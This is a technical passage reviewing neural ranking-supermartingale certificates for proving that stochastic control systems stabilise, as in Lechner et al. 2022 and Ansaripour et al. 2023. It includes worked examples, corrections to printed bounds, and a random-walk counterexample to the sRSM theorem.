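Rescaling V shows that the printed bound can't be right. Multiplying V by 100 also multiplies ε and L_V by 100 but proves nothing new about the system, so a valid bound should not improve. The corrected bound stays the same because the factors of 100 cancel. In the printed bound, c doesn't grow with the other quantities, so the bound gets smaller.

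The printed bound can be smaller than the true probability. Let X = [0, 1] and Xₛ = [0, 0.5], and let x′ = ωx, where ω is 0 with probability 1/10 and 1 with probability 9/10, so the state either jumps to 0 or stays where it is. This system satisfies the theorem's assumptions, with c = 1. Take V(x) = 100x. Outside Xₛ, V falls by 10x on average, which is more than 5, so ε = 5. From x₀ = 1, the printed formula gives an upper bound of about one in a billion on the probability of needing 100 steps or more to reach Xₛ. The true probability is 0.9⁹⁹, or about three in 100,000. The corrected formula gives 0.93, which is a valid bound but nearly useless.

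The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 1 or the first two time bounds, and the printed formula is valid whenever L_V is at most 1. In the robot example L_V is exactly 1, so the two formulas agree. The mistake doesn't come from the earlier work on programs, where Chatterjee and colleagues limit the change in the certificate itself. In their follow-up work, Ansaripour and colleagues, who include all four of the original paper's authors, multiply the greatest step size by L_V to get a similar limit.

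The earlier work by Chatterjee and colleagues also extends Hoeffding's inequality to supermartingales, which gives a tighter bound than Azuma's. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the width of the range in which each change lies, whereas Azuma's depends on the largest absolute change. Before entry, each change in Y lies between −L_V·c + ε and L_V·c + ε. This range has width 2L_V·c for any ε, so Hoeffding's inequality allows b = L_V·c. For the robot at 2,500 steps, this lowers the unsimplified bound from about two in 100,000 to about two in 100 billion.

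On a compact state space, another exponential bound holds that needs neither c nor L_V. If M is the largest value of V on X, the average time to reach the set is at most M/ε from every state. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the system is still outside the set after 2M/ε steps (rounded up) is at most one half. The same argument applies from any state outside the set, so each further block of that length halves this bound.

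This bound is much better for the one-dimensional loop, where M = 1 and a block is 10 steps long. After 100 steps it gives less than 0.1%, compared with 5% from Markov's inequality and about 6% from Azuma's with b = 0.6 + 0.2. The loop moves up to 0.6 in one step in a space only 2 wide. Azuma's inequality is weak for such large steps but does well for systems like the robot, which take many small steps.

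### A stable system without an RSM

An RSM proves more than the definition of stability requires, because it also guarantees that the system enters the set in a finite average time.

Some stable systems therefore have no RSM. One is the system from the first section that halves its distance to [−0.4, 0.4] at each step and never enters. On X = [−1, 1] it satisfies every assumption that Theorem 1 makes about the system. If an RSM V existed, its value would fall by at least ε at every step, so it would be negative after more than V(x₀)/ε steps. No function V can avoid this, continuous or not, so more training would not help.

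Like the coin-tossing program in the previous section, systems that enter the set with probability one but take infinitely long on average have no RSM either. They matter for the later work to determine which stable systems have a certificate.

For the halving rule, a slightly larger target set easily avoids the problem. The system can't leave [−0.41, 0.41] either, and V(x) = |x| is an RSM for this target with ε = 0.005.

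## 2022: learning a neural certificate and checking it on a grid

For the one-dimensional loop, V(x) = |x| is easy to guess and takes two lines to check. Both steps are harder for a pendulum controlled by a network with thousands of weights. Lechner and colleagues don't guess V but train a neural network to serve as it. Checking this V is difficult because the expected decrease has to hold at infinitely many states, and there is generally no usable formula for the expected value of a neural network. They therefore test a stricter inequality at finitely many grid points and use an upper bound in place of the expectation.

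### The algorithm

The user gives the algorithm the dynamics f and the policy π, their Lipschitz constants L_f and L_π, the disturbance distribution d, and the stabilisation set Xₛ.

1. Lay a grid over the states outside Xₛ, so that each of them lies within a distance τ (the mesh) of some grid point.
2. At each grid point, draw N random disturbances and store the N next states that they lead to.
3. Train V to reduce a loss that measures how badly it violates the decrease condition on the stored states.
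4. Compute a Lipschitz constant L_V of the trained network by multiplying its layer factors, and set K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).
5. At each grid point x̃, check whether E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τK.
6. If every grid point passes, report that Xₛ is stable. Otherwise draw N more next states at the failing points, add them to the store and go back to step 3.

If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". This is not evidence of instability, because the training may have gone badly, the mesh may be too coarse, or the system may be stable without having an RSM.

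The main part of the loss copies the check. For each grid point, it takes the average of V over the stored next states, subtracts V(x̃) and adds τK. A positive result means that the point seems to violate the inequality, and the result counts towards the loss. A negative result counts as zero. The loss is the average over all grid points:

L_RSM = average over x̃ of max{ mean of V over the stored next states − V(x̃) + τK, 0 }.

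Rescaling V would not help, so what counts is how far V falls relative to how steep it is. A second term therefore penalises steepness:

L_Lipschitz = max{ L_V − δ/(τ(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)), 0 }.

It is zero exactly when τK is at most a chosen threshold δ. Lechner and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, which would push V to be steeper. The follow-up paper *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* has the right sign.

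Lechner and colleagues prove that if V passes the check and is not too steep, its loss tends to zero with probability one as the number of samples grows. So in the limit, the loss doesn't penalise a correct certificate. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

The feedback in step 6 is weaker than in the earlier learner-verifier loops for systems without noise, where the verifier supplies new states to train on. Here the training set contains all the grid points from the start, and a failing point only receives more samples, which make the estimate of the expectation more accurate but give the point no extra weight in the loss. Ansaripour and colleagues later started training on a coarser grid and added points from the fine grid when they failed the check. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), the verifier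 either refines the mesh around a failing point or returns the point to the learner.

### From the grid points to all states

The term τK in step 5 is a safety margin that covers the states between grid points. To see why it suffices, take any state x outside Xₛ and a grid point x̃ within τ of x. Suppose the same disturbance ω acts on both.

- The policy's actions at x and x̃ differ by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ.
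- The next states then differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)·τ.
- The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)·τ.

The last bound holds for every ω, so it also holds for the averages over ω. In addition, V(x) is at most L_V·τ lower than V(x̃). Together these give

V(x) − E[V(x′)] ≥ V(x̃) − E[V(x̃′)] − τK,

where x′ and x̃′ are the next states. If the expected decrease exceeds τK at a grid point, the right-hand side is positive. Call it the surplus at that point. There are finitely many grid points, so the smallest surplus is positive too, and it can serve as ε for every state outside Xₛ.

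The noise does not increase the margin, because the argument compares the two states under the same disturbance. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) had already derived the same K for systems without noise. That paper estimated partly unknown dynamics from measurements, so its conclusion holds only with a chosen high probability.

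The state space must be compact for a finite grid to cover it. On an unbounded space, a grid with a fixed mesh would need infinitely many points, and even if they all passed, their surpluses could shrink towards zero, so that no positive ε would work for every state. Compactness also guarantees that V is bounded below, so the algorithm doesn't have to check that V is nonnegative. As the first section explained, adding a large enough constant m makes V nonnegative, and m cancels in the expected decrease. The stability proof only requires that m exists, but the time bounds depend on its value. The Lipschitz constant gives a way to calculate one, because V can't be lower than V(x₀) − L_V·D, where D is the greatest distance from x₀ to any state.

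However, compactness can't replace the Lipschitz condition. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method to systems with unsafe states, states that continuous functions on a compact set are Lipschitz continuous. The square root on [0, 1] is a counterexample, since its slope grows without bound near zero. The error is harmless because the paper separately assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, and the networks are Lipschitz continuous by construction.

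The margin also determines how fine the grid has to be. V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, so its expected decrease is at most L_V times the average distance that the system moves in one step. The check can therefore pass only at grid points where this average distance exceeds τ(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1), so a system that moves slowly needs a fine grid. The robot from the first section gets 0.005 closer to its target per step on average. With the distance as V, K is 2, so the mesh τ must be below 0.0025. Covering the 9 units between start and target then takes more than 1,800 grid points, even in one dimension.

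For the pendulum, one unit of torque changes the next angular velocity by 8 and the next angle by 0.4. L_f is therefore at least 8.4, and the factor L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 is at least 9.4 for any policy. At a mesh of 0.01, the check can pass only where the pendulum moves by more than 0.094 per step, which is large for a state space where |θ| + |v| is at most 0.5.

### Eight cells for the one-dimensional loop

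The dynamics of the one-dimensional loop are x′ = x + u + 0.1ω, with the policy u = −0.5x. A change in x or u changes the next state by the same amount, so L_f = 1. The policy has L_π = 0.5, and V(x) = |x| has L_V = 1. This gives

K = 1·(1·(0.5 + 1) + 1) = 2.5.

The states outside Xₛ = [−0.4, 0.4] form two intervals of length 0.6. Dividing each interval into four cells and placing a grid point at the centre of each cell gives a mesh of τ = 0.075 and a margin of τK = 0.1875. The expected decrease at x is 0.5|x|, and the negative side mirrors the positive one.

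| Grid point | Expected decrease | Surplus over the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0.2375 | 0.05 |
| 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| 0.775 | 0.3875 | 0.2 |
| 0.925 | 0.4625 | 0.275 |

All eight points pass, which proves that V is an RSM with ε = 0.05. Three cells on each side would be too few. The mesh would be 0.1, and the decrease at the innermost point (at 0.5) would be 0.25, which equals the margin but has to exceed it.

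The proof of stability is as good as the hand-derived one, but its time bound is looser. From x = 1, the bound is 1/0.05 = 20 steps, compared with a hand-derived bound of 5 steps and a true time of at most 2.

Most of the loss arises because K adds the effects of state and action, which here partly cancel. When x rises by 0.075, the action falls by 0.0375, so the next state rises by only 0.0375, but K allows for a rise of 0.1125. The whole loop, x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Using that constant directly gives K = 1·(0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a margin of 0.1125, ε = 0.125 and a bound of 8 steps. This kind of loss is probably common, since a stabilising controller works by counteracting the state.

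The rest of the gap arises similarly, because K allows for V(x) being lower than at the grid point while the expected next value is higher, but in this loop the two rise and fall together. The decrease 0.5|x| varies by at most 0.0375 between a grid point and the edge of its cell. A margin of that size would give ε = 0.2, the same value as the calculation by hand. Later work narrows the gap with tighter Lipschitz bounds.

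### A certain bound on the expectation

When the certificate is a neural network, the verifier has to compute an upper bound on its expected value. Lechner and colleagues rule out sampling because it gives only statistical bounds.

Such bounds could be quite strong. Allowing each of 50,000 grid points an error chance of one in five million would limit the total chance of error to 1%, and the number of samples required grows only slowly as the permitted error shrinks. But the loop repeats the check each time it retrains V, and each repetition could accept a bad candidate by luck, so the error allowance would have to cover all the rounds. The conclusion would still be that the system is probably stable with probability one, which is weaker than a proof.

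A proof needs a bound that can't be too low. At a fixed grid point x̃, let F(ω) = V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) be the value of V after the disturbance ω. Divide the disturbances into cells N₁, …, Nₖ. Within each cell F is never above its highest value there, so

E[F(ω)] ≤ P(N₁)·(highest F in N₁) + … + P(Nₖ)·(highest F in Nₖ),

where P(Nᵢ) is the probability that the disturbance falls in Nᵢ.

At x̃ = 0.475 in the one-dimensional loop, the next state is 0.2375 + 0.1ω. If [−1, 1] is split into four equal cells, each has probability ¼, and the highest values of V in them are 0.1875, 0.2375, 0.2875 and 0.3375. Their average, 0.2625, is the verifier's upper bound on the expected next value of V, which is actually 0.2375. The verifier can therefore guarantee a decrease of 0.475 − 0.2625 = 0.2125. This exceeds the required margin of 0.1875 by 0.025, whereas the true expected decrease exceeds it by 0.05. With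 two cells, the guaranteed decrease would only equal the margin, so the point would fail. With one cell, the verifier would require the decrease to hold under the worst disturbance, and the point would fail by more.

Lechner and colleagues compute an upper bound on V in each cell with interval arithmetic, following a method that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. The method replaces each input with a range and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. The upper bound on V is never too low, but it can be too high. For example, |x| can be written as the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, each unit lies between 0 and 0.1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.2 for the sum. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two units can't both be positive. Smaller cells reduce this error.

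The formula printed in the paper uses "maxvol", the largest volume of any cell, in place of each cell's probability. The two agree if the disturbance is uniform on a region of volume one and the cells are equal. Otherwise the printed formula can give far too small a bound. Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 0.1] and the cells are equal. Their total volume is 0.1, so the printed formula gives a "bound" of 0.1 for the constant function V = 1. A constant function has L_V = 0 and hence K = 0, so the check only requires the bound to be less than 1, and V would pass for every system.

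The probability integral transform corrects the formula. Let G(ω) be the probability that the disturbance is at most ω. If ω has a continuous distribution, u = G(ω) is uniform on [0, 1], so the volume of a cell of u-values is its probability. Several independent disturbances can be transformed one at a time, which is why the method assumes independent components. Lechner and colleagues mention the transform only for unbounded disturbances, but the formula needs it for bounded ones too. Žikelić and colleagues repeat the formula in their appendix, but their main text correctly describes multiplying each interval bound by its probability weight. For noise with the triangular density 1 − |ω| on [−1, 1], four cells of equal width have weights ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛.

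The transform is of limited use for unbounded noise, because the outermost cells still contain arbitrarily large disturbances, for which V needs some other upper bound. Additive Gaussian noise would also eventually push the system out of any bounded state space, which violates the method's assumptions.

### The 2022 experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested the algorithm on the noisy pendulum and on a system with two state variables,

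x₁′ = x₁ + 0.045x₂ + 0.45u + 0.015ω₁

x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + 0.5u + 0.005ω₂,

with the same clipping of u, triangular noise and policy size (two hidden layers of 128 units) as for the pendulum. The limits on the sum of the absolute coordinates are also the same, 0.5 for the state space and 0.2 for the stabilisation set.

Lechner and colleagues trained the policies by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward that decreases as the squared distance from the origin grows (with less weight on velocity for the pendulum) and a penalty on steepness. The certificates are smaller networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units. Training started with N = 20 next states per grid point and used τ = 0.1 in the loss, 10 to 50 times the mesh used in the check. The larger τ forces V to fall by much more than the verifier requires, which leaves room for rounding errors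 and for the excess in the expectation bound.

If the check fails for four rounds, the program refines the grid by multiplying the mesh by 0.2. An optional setting also refines the grid locally. When V decreases in expectation at every grid point, but by less than the margin at some, the program divides the cells around those points into cells with a tenth of the mesh and checks them again. The experiments compared runs with and without this option on a machine with four processor cores, 32 GB of memory and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

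| System | Local refinement | Rounds | Mesh | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | no | 4 | 0.002 | 559 s |
| Two-variable system | yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 s |
| Pendulum | no | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 s |
| Pendulum | yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 s |

The algorithm found a function that passed the check in all four cases. The paper's main results are the faster run times for each system, 559 and 176 seconds. Local refinement made the algorithm about eleven times faster on the pendulum and about five times slower on the other system, and Lechner and colleagues conclude that no general statement about its value is possible. That seems right, since there are only two systems and one run time for each setting.

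They tested the expectation bounds separately. At 100 random states of the pendulum, they compared the bound for the final certificate with an average over 1,000 sampled next states. The bound was close to the sampled average even with a modest number of cells, and got closer as the cells got smaller. This suggests that the program weights each cell by its probability, although the printed formula uses its volume. The untransformed noise fills a square of area 4, so weighting by volume would give values about four times too high for a positive V.

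The test was easy, though. The pendulum's noise shifts the next state by at most 0.0071, so V hardly varies from one disturbance to another. A system with strong noise, or with noise in many coordinates, would need many more cells for similar accuracy.

### The cost of the grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the two-variable experiments, the region outside the stabilisation set has an area of 0.42. At a mesh of 0.002, each grid point covers the states whose absolute differences from it add up to at most 0.002, which is an area of 0.000008. Covering the region takes at least 0.42/0.000008 = 52,500 points.

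The same shape in four dimensions takes at least

(0.5⁴ − 0.2⁴)/0.002⁴ ≈ 3.8 billion

points. An ordinary grid of square cells is less efficient than this minimum. It needs about 105,000 points in two dimensions and about 41 billion in four. If the run time grew in proportion to the minimum number of points, the 559 seconds would become about 15 months. A system with four state variables is still small: a cart that balances a pole has four, and a drone has about twelve.

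Refining the mesh also takes more computation. Making it five times finer multiplies the number of points by 25 in two dimensions and by 625 in four. At every grid point, the verifier goes through all the cells used to bound the expectation, and their number grows exponentially with the number of disturbances. With ten cells per disturbance, there are 100 cells for two disturbances and 10,000 for four.

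On the other hand, the method works well with large policy networks. Ansaripour and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows only linearly with the size of the policy network. The verifier runs the policy once at each grid point instead of analysing it over a whole region, and it has to evaluate only V and the dynamics on intervals. The pendulum's policy has about 17,000 weights, so running it at 52,500 points takes less than a billion multiplications, a fraction of a second on a graphics card. By contrast, exact methods for ReLU networks may have to consider which units are on and which are off, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units.

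The computation grows linearly if the mesh stays the same, but a larger network can have a larger Lipschitz bound, because the bound is a product over layers. If K doubles, the mesh has to be half as large for the same margin, which takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four. This is the practical reason for penalising steepness in training. Žikelić and colleagues report that small Lipschitz constants allow a wider mesh and speed up verification significantly.

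### The sets that the system must not leave

The algorithm assumes, without checking, that the system stays in the state space and in the stabilisation set. The verdict "stable" depends on both assumptions.

As the first section showed, the pendulum violates both assumptions under the printed equations. The two-variable system does too. The state x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0 lies on the edge of the stabilisation set. From there, a negative action u = −a lowers x₁ by 0.45a but moves x₂ away from zero by 0.5a, so the sum |x₁| + |x₂| does not fall. A positive action raises both terms. Even with the best choice, u = 0, the noise takes the system out of the set at least half the time. The same calculation at x₁ = 0.5 shows that the system can leave the state space under any policy.

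The four successful runs therefore do not prove that either system is stable. Interval arithmetic could test the missing assumptions by bounding the next state for each cell of the two sets under all possible disturbances. Both benchmarks would fail this test, so they would need different sets or, for the stabilisation set, a certificate that allows the system to leave and return.

### Training the policy together with the certificate

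If a policy doesn't stabilise the system, no amount of training will produce a valid V. Lechner and colleagues suggested minimising the same loss over the weights of both networks, so that training can change the policy too. The verifier stays the same, and its guarantee applies to the final policy.

*Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* tried this on the two-variable system. The policy was first trained by PPO, with a reward of 1 inside the stabilisation set and 0 outside. Then either the policy was frozen and only the certificate was trained, or both were trained. Neither version succeeded without PPO training. Each case with PPO training was run ten times.

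| PPO iterations | Verified with frozen policy | Verified with joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Joint training turned failure into success in only 3 of 40 runs. Increasing ordinary reinforcement learning from 20 to 50 iterations raised the frozen policy's successes from zero to ten. These results suggest that joint training can repair a policy that is nearly good enough but can't make up for a poor initial one.

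In one failed run, joint training after 20 PPO iterations produced a certificate V that satisfied the decrease condition everywhere except at a single state near a corner. The loss averages over all grid points, so one violation barely affects it, but the verifier still rejects the certificate. Removing the violation would have required both networks to change over the whole state space, which gradient descent was unlikely to do. If the policy holds the system almost still at such a point, V can fall there by at most its steepness times the small distance moved. No V can then pass the check at that point, so only a change in the policy could remove the violation.

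## 2023: stabilisation sets that the system can leave

The 2022 theorem assumes that the system cannot leave the stabilisation set, but the systems in both of the paper's benchmarks can. At the ATVA conference in 2023, Ansaripour and colleagues presented a stronger certificate that tried to remove this assumption. Their theorem is false, because a simple random walk satisfies all its conditions and never settles. A sound certificate for systems that can leave the set had existed since 2016, but the grid check can't verify it.

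### Why staying is harder to prove than reaching

The walk lives on the interval from 0 to 10. It moves up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6, and the ends of the interval cut off any step that would go beyond them:

x′ = min(10, max(0, x + ω)), with ω = +1 or −1.

Let the stabilisation set be Xₛ = [0, 2.5). The function V(x) = x is an RSM for this set. Between 2.5 and 9, it falls by an average of 0.6·1 − 0.4·1 = 0.2 per step. Above 9, the average fall is larger because the upper end of the state space shortens the upward steps. The walk therefore reaches the set with probability one from every start.

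With probability one, the walk leaves the set infinitely often. Three upward steps in a row take it to 3 or above from any state, and this happens with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. If time is divided into blocks of three steps, the blocks are independent, so with probability one infinitely many of them consist only of upward steps.

The RSM conditions can't rule this out, since they limit the expected change of V only outside the set. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) therefore restates the 2022 theorem to conclude only that the system reaches the set.

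Staying in a set is harder to prove than reaching it, because a finite record of a trajectory can show that the system has reached the set but not that it has left it for the last time. A proof of reaching can stop following the system once it enters the set, whereas a proof of staying has to cover every later visit, and there may be infinitely many.

Even a function that falls on average at every state, inside and outside the set, may not be enough to prove that the system settles. *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties* (Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) describes a system on the integers 0, −1, −2, … called the moonwalk. From −n, it jumps back to 0 with probability 0.5/(n + 1) and otherwise moves one step down, except that from 0 it always moves down. The state falls by at least ½ per step on average. But the jump probabilities add up to infinity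 along any unbroken descent, so the system almost surely returns to 0 infinitely often. If the jump probability is 0.5/(n + 1)² instead, the sum is finite, and the system jumps back only finitely often. The average fall alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but it would be conclusive if the function also had a lower bound or bounded jumps.

### A buffer around an inner set

The certificate of Ansaripour and colleagues requires V to fall in part of the stabilisation set as well. Let Δ be the greatest distance that the system can move in one step, and L_V a Lipschitz constant of V. A stabilising ranking supermartingale (sRSM) is a Lipschitz continuous function V with positive constants ε, M and δ such that

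1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
2. E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M, and
3. V(x) ≥ M + L_V·Δ + δ for every x outside Xₛ.

The states with V(x) ≤ M form an inner set S, which lies inside Xₛ because of the third condition. The rest of Xₛ is a buffer. One step can raise V by at most L_V·Δ, so the system can't leave Xₛ from S in one step. To leave, it must first land in the buffer, and V must then rise by at least another δ, even though V falls on average there.

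The theorem asserts that Xₛ is almost-surely asymptotically stable if it has an sRSM. The proof rests on two claims.

First, the system reaches S with probability one from every starting state. This follows from the argument for ordinary RSMs, with S as the target.

The second claim is that from a state in S, the system ever leaves Xₛ with probability at most

p = (M + L_V·Δ)/(M + L_V·Δ + δ),

which is less than 1. To show this, Ansaripour and colleagues consider the moment when the system steps out of S. V is then at most M + L_V·Δ. They follow V from there and freeze it if the system returns to S. The frozen process is a nonnegative supermartingale, so Kushner's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching M + L_V·Δ + δ to the starting value divided by that level, which is at most p.

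The two claims would imply the theorem. Each time the system is in S, it leaves Xₛ with probability at most p, and if it leaves, it returns to S. So the probability that it leaves and returns more than N times is at most pᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

### The walk as a counterexample

For the walk, V(x) = x has L_V = 1, and no step is longer than Δ = 1. We use M = 1 and δ = 0.5. The first condition holds because V is nonnegative. The second holds with ε = 0.2 because V falls by at least 0.2 on average from every state at or above 1. The third requires V to be at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 outside Xₛ = [0, 2.5), and it is. So V is an sRSM, and by the theorem the walk should settle in Xₛ.

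As shown above, the walk leaves Xₛ infinitely often. From an integer start, it always leaves to 3, which is 0.5 from the set, so the distance doesn't tend to zero. The walk also leaves often. In the long run, steps from k up to k + 1 must balance steps from k + 1 down to k, so the walk spends ⅔ as much time at k + 1 as at k. It therefore spends about 34% of its time at 0, 22% at 1, 15% at 2, and 29% at 3 or above. On average, it takes about 12 steps to get from 2 to 3 and about 5 to get back.

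The theorem's bound on the time spent outside Xₛ fails too. It limits the expected total to

V(x₀)/ε + (M + L_V·Δ)(Γ + L_V·Δ)/(δ·ε),

where Γ is the highest value of V on Xₛ. For the walk started at 0, this is 2·3.5/(0.5·0.2) = 70 steps. The walk exceeds 70 steps outside after about 250 steps on average, and the true total is infinite.

The example also satisfies the learning algorithm's extra assumptions. Its state space is compact and its dynamics have Lipschitz constant 1. On a grid with mesh 0.05, the required margin is τK = 0.05·2 = 0.1, and V passes at every point the verifier has to check. If the learner proposed this V, the verifier would wrongly certify the system as stable.

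### Where the proof goes wrong

The error is in the second claim, which applies the bound p to the system's whole future. The bound holds for a single excursion, which begins when the system steps out of S and ends when it returns to S or leaves Xₛ. The system may make infinitely many excursions.

In the walk, an excursion begins with a step from 1 to 2. From there the walk moves to 3 with probability 0.4 and back to 1 with probability 0.6. The bound p = 2/2.5 = 0.8 is therefore correct for one excursion. But the probability that the first k excursions all stay below 3 is 0.6ᵏ, which tends to zero, so a walk that starts in S leaves Xₛ with probability one.

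The error in the written proof comes just after Ansaripour and colleagues condition on an excursion beginning. They need to bound the probability that some excursion leaves Xₛ, but they consider only whether an excursion from a given state leaves Xₛ before returning to S. The frozen process does not show what happens after that return. Since V may rise inside S, each return can lead to another excursion that could leave Xₛ. At 0, for example, V rises by 0.4 on average.

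Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) recall Orey's theorem, which concerns two sets A and B such that the chance of later reaching B is at least some fixed q > 0 from every state in A. A system that visits A infinitely often then almost surely visits B infinitely often too. An sRSM guarantees infinitely many visits to S. So if the chance of leaving Xₛ is at least q from every state in S, the system almost surely leaves infinitely often, whatever M and δ are. Ansaripour and colleagues illustrate their certificate with a one-dimensional system in which every state can be reached from every other. If the chance of leaving Xₛ has a positive lower bound on S, as seems likely for a bounded interval, this example contradicts their own theorem.

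*Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016), by Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić, had already used powers of p correctly. It proves persistence in a set C with a function η that is nonnegative outside C, falls by ε per step on average throughout C, and changes by a bounded amount at each step. A separate ranking supermartingale ensures that the program reaches states where η is below some negative level. From there, the chance of ever leaving C is at most some p < 1. This bound holds for the whole future because η keeps falling without limit, so the program moves ever further from the boundary. The sRSM has no such condition inside S, and it couldn't have one on a compact state space, because a continuous function can't fall for ever there.

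No correction or published reply seems to have appeared by late 2026. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, cite the 2023 paper and use a similar construction for systems in continuous time. Inside the target set, their function must decrease except in an inner region where it is below a level α. They conclude that the system stays in the target set with probability at least 1 − α/β, where β is a higher level. This bound seems to have the same gap, since it also covers only one climb from α to β.

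### What an sRSM does prove

The first claim is correct. The system reaches S with probability one from every starting state, in an average time of at most V(x₀)/ε. For the walk started at 10, the bound is 50 steps and the true average is about 35. The same result applies whenever the system is outside S, so the system visits S infinitely often, which is recurrence rather than stability.

Chakarov and colleagues had already given a rule for recurrence with nearly the same conditions. It requires a nonnegative V that falls by a fixed amount on average outside the target and rises by at most some constant H inside. An sRSM satisfies the rule with S as the target, and H can be L_V·Δ.

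The rise H also limits how much time the system spends outside the inner set. V can't fall below zero, so in the long run the rises must make up for the falls. If V falls by at least ε where V ≥ M and rises by at most H elsewhere, the long-run share of time with V ≥ M is at most H/(H + ε). For the walk, H is 0.4 and ε is 0.2, so the share is at most 0.4/0.6, or about 67%, and the true share is 66%.

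A particular certificate can also be rescued if, for some level c of at least M, the set {V ≤ c} lies inside Xₛ and is closed under the dynamics. Once the system reaches S, it is inside {V ≤ c} and can't leave. Interval arithmetic could test this condition. The walk would fail at every level below 10, but a system with small, bounded noise might well pass.

### The 2023 experiments

Ansaripour and colleagues tested their algorithm on modified versions of the 2022 benchmarks. They first trained the policy with PPO, then trained it together with V. Both were networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They set M = 1, since V can be rescaled, and made V nonnegative with a final softplus layer, which replaces the network's output z with log(1 + eᶻ). The verifier applied the grid check wherever V might be at least 1 and used interval arithmetic for the third condition.

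They also compared two versions of the training loss. One required V to fall by a fixed 0.1 at each training point, and the other by the verifier's margin, τK.

| System | Required fall in training | Rounds | Mesh | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0007 | 3,660 s |
| Two-variable system | τK | 7 | 0.0007 | 4,405 s |
| Pendulum | 0.1 | 8 | 0.003 | 7,004 s |
| Pendulum | τK | 4 | 0.003 | 2,619 s |

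All four runs produced a function that passed the checks. The main results are the faster times, 3,660 and 2,619 seconds. Training with the verifier's margin more than halved the time for the pendulum but increased it for the other system. The claimed escape probability p was 0.97 for the pendulum, so even if the theorem were true, the certificate would have allowed many departures before the system settled.

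The stabilisation sets were large. The two-variable system has the state space |x₁| ≤ 0.7, |x₂| ≤ 0.7, and its stabilisation set is all of this except two corner rectangles measuring 0.1 by 0.3, or 97% of the area. For the pendulum, angle and angular velocity both range from −3 to 3, and the excluded rectangles measure 0.1 by 3. The set covers 98% of the state space, so even a pendulum hanging 160° from upright counts as stabilised. The inner set may be much smaller, because the training also pushes V below 1 on the states where both coordinates are at most 0.2 in absolute value.

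The third condition probably explains these sizes. V has to rise by more than L_V·Δ between the inner set and the outside of Xₛ. For L_V, the verifier uses the product of the layer factors, which can be far higher than the true steepness of V in that region. With the true steepness, the gap between the two regions would have to be a little over one maximal step. If the product is ten times the true steepness, the gap has to be more than ten maximal steps.

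The runs can therefore show at most that the systems reach the inner set, and even that requires the system to remain in the state space. Under the printed equations, the two-variable system doesn't. From x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, the next value of x₁ is

0.7 + 0.0196·0.7 + 0.002u + 0.002ω₁,

which is at least 0.709 for any allowed action and disturbance. The code may hold the state within bounds, but the equations don't include such a step. The pendulum's motor is strong enough for a suitable policy to keep the system inside, though the algorithm doesn't check that the trained policy does so.

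### A sound certificate for staying

A valid certificate has to limit V inside the stabilisation set too. In the additive persistence rule of Chakarov and colleagues, V is nonnegative and

- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) for every x in Xₛ, and
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside Xₛ, with a fixed ε > 0.

On average, V never rises, and it falls by ε whenever the system is outside Xₛ. The paper prints the constant as negative, evidently by mistake, and adds a positive lower bound on V outside Xₛ, which already follows from these conditions.

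The proof is shorter than for an RSM, because there is no need to freeze V on entry. Adding up the expected changes over the first n steps gives

0 ≤ E[V(xₙ)] ≤ V(x₀) − ε·(expected number of visits outside Xₛ before step n).

The expected number of visits is at most V(x₀)/ε for every n, so the same bound holds for the total over all time. Because the total has a finite expected value, it is finite with probability one. The system is therefore outside Xₛ at only finitely many steps, after which it stays inside.

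The persistence rule is a special case of a certificate for more general properties. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give the conditions for a Streett pair, which requires that a system that visits a set A infinitely often also visits a set B infinitely often. On average, V must fall by ε in the part of A outside B and must not rise outside both sets. V is unconstrained inside B. If B is empty and A is everything outside Xₛ, the system may leave Xₛ only finitely often, and the conditions become those of the persistence rule.

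One of the examples of Chakarov and colleagues shows what the rule can do. A number x between 0 and 1 becomes x² or 2x − x², each with probability ½. The stabilisation set consists of the states up to 0.05 and those from 0.95. The system can leave this set from every state except 0 and 1. From 0.04, for instance, the second option leads to 0.0784. Take V(x) = x(1 − x). Its expected next value is

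x(1 − x)(1 − x + x²),

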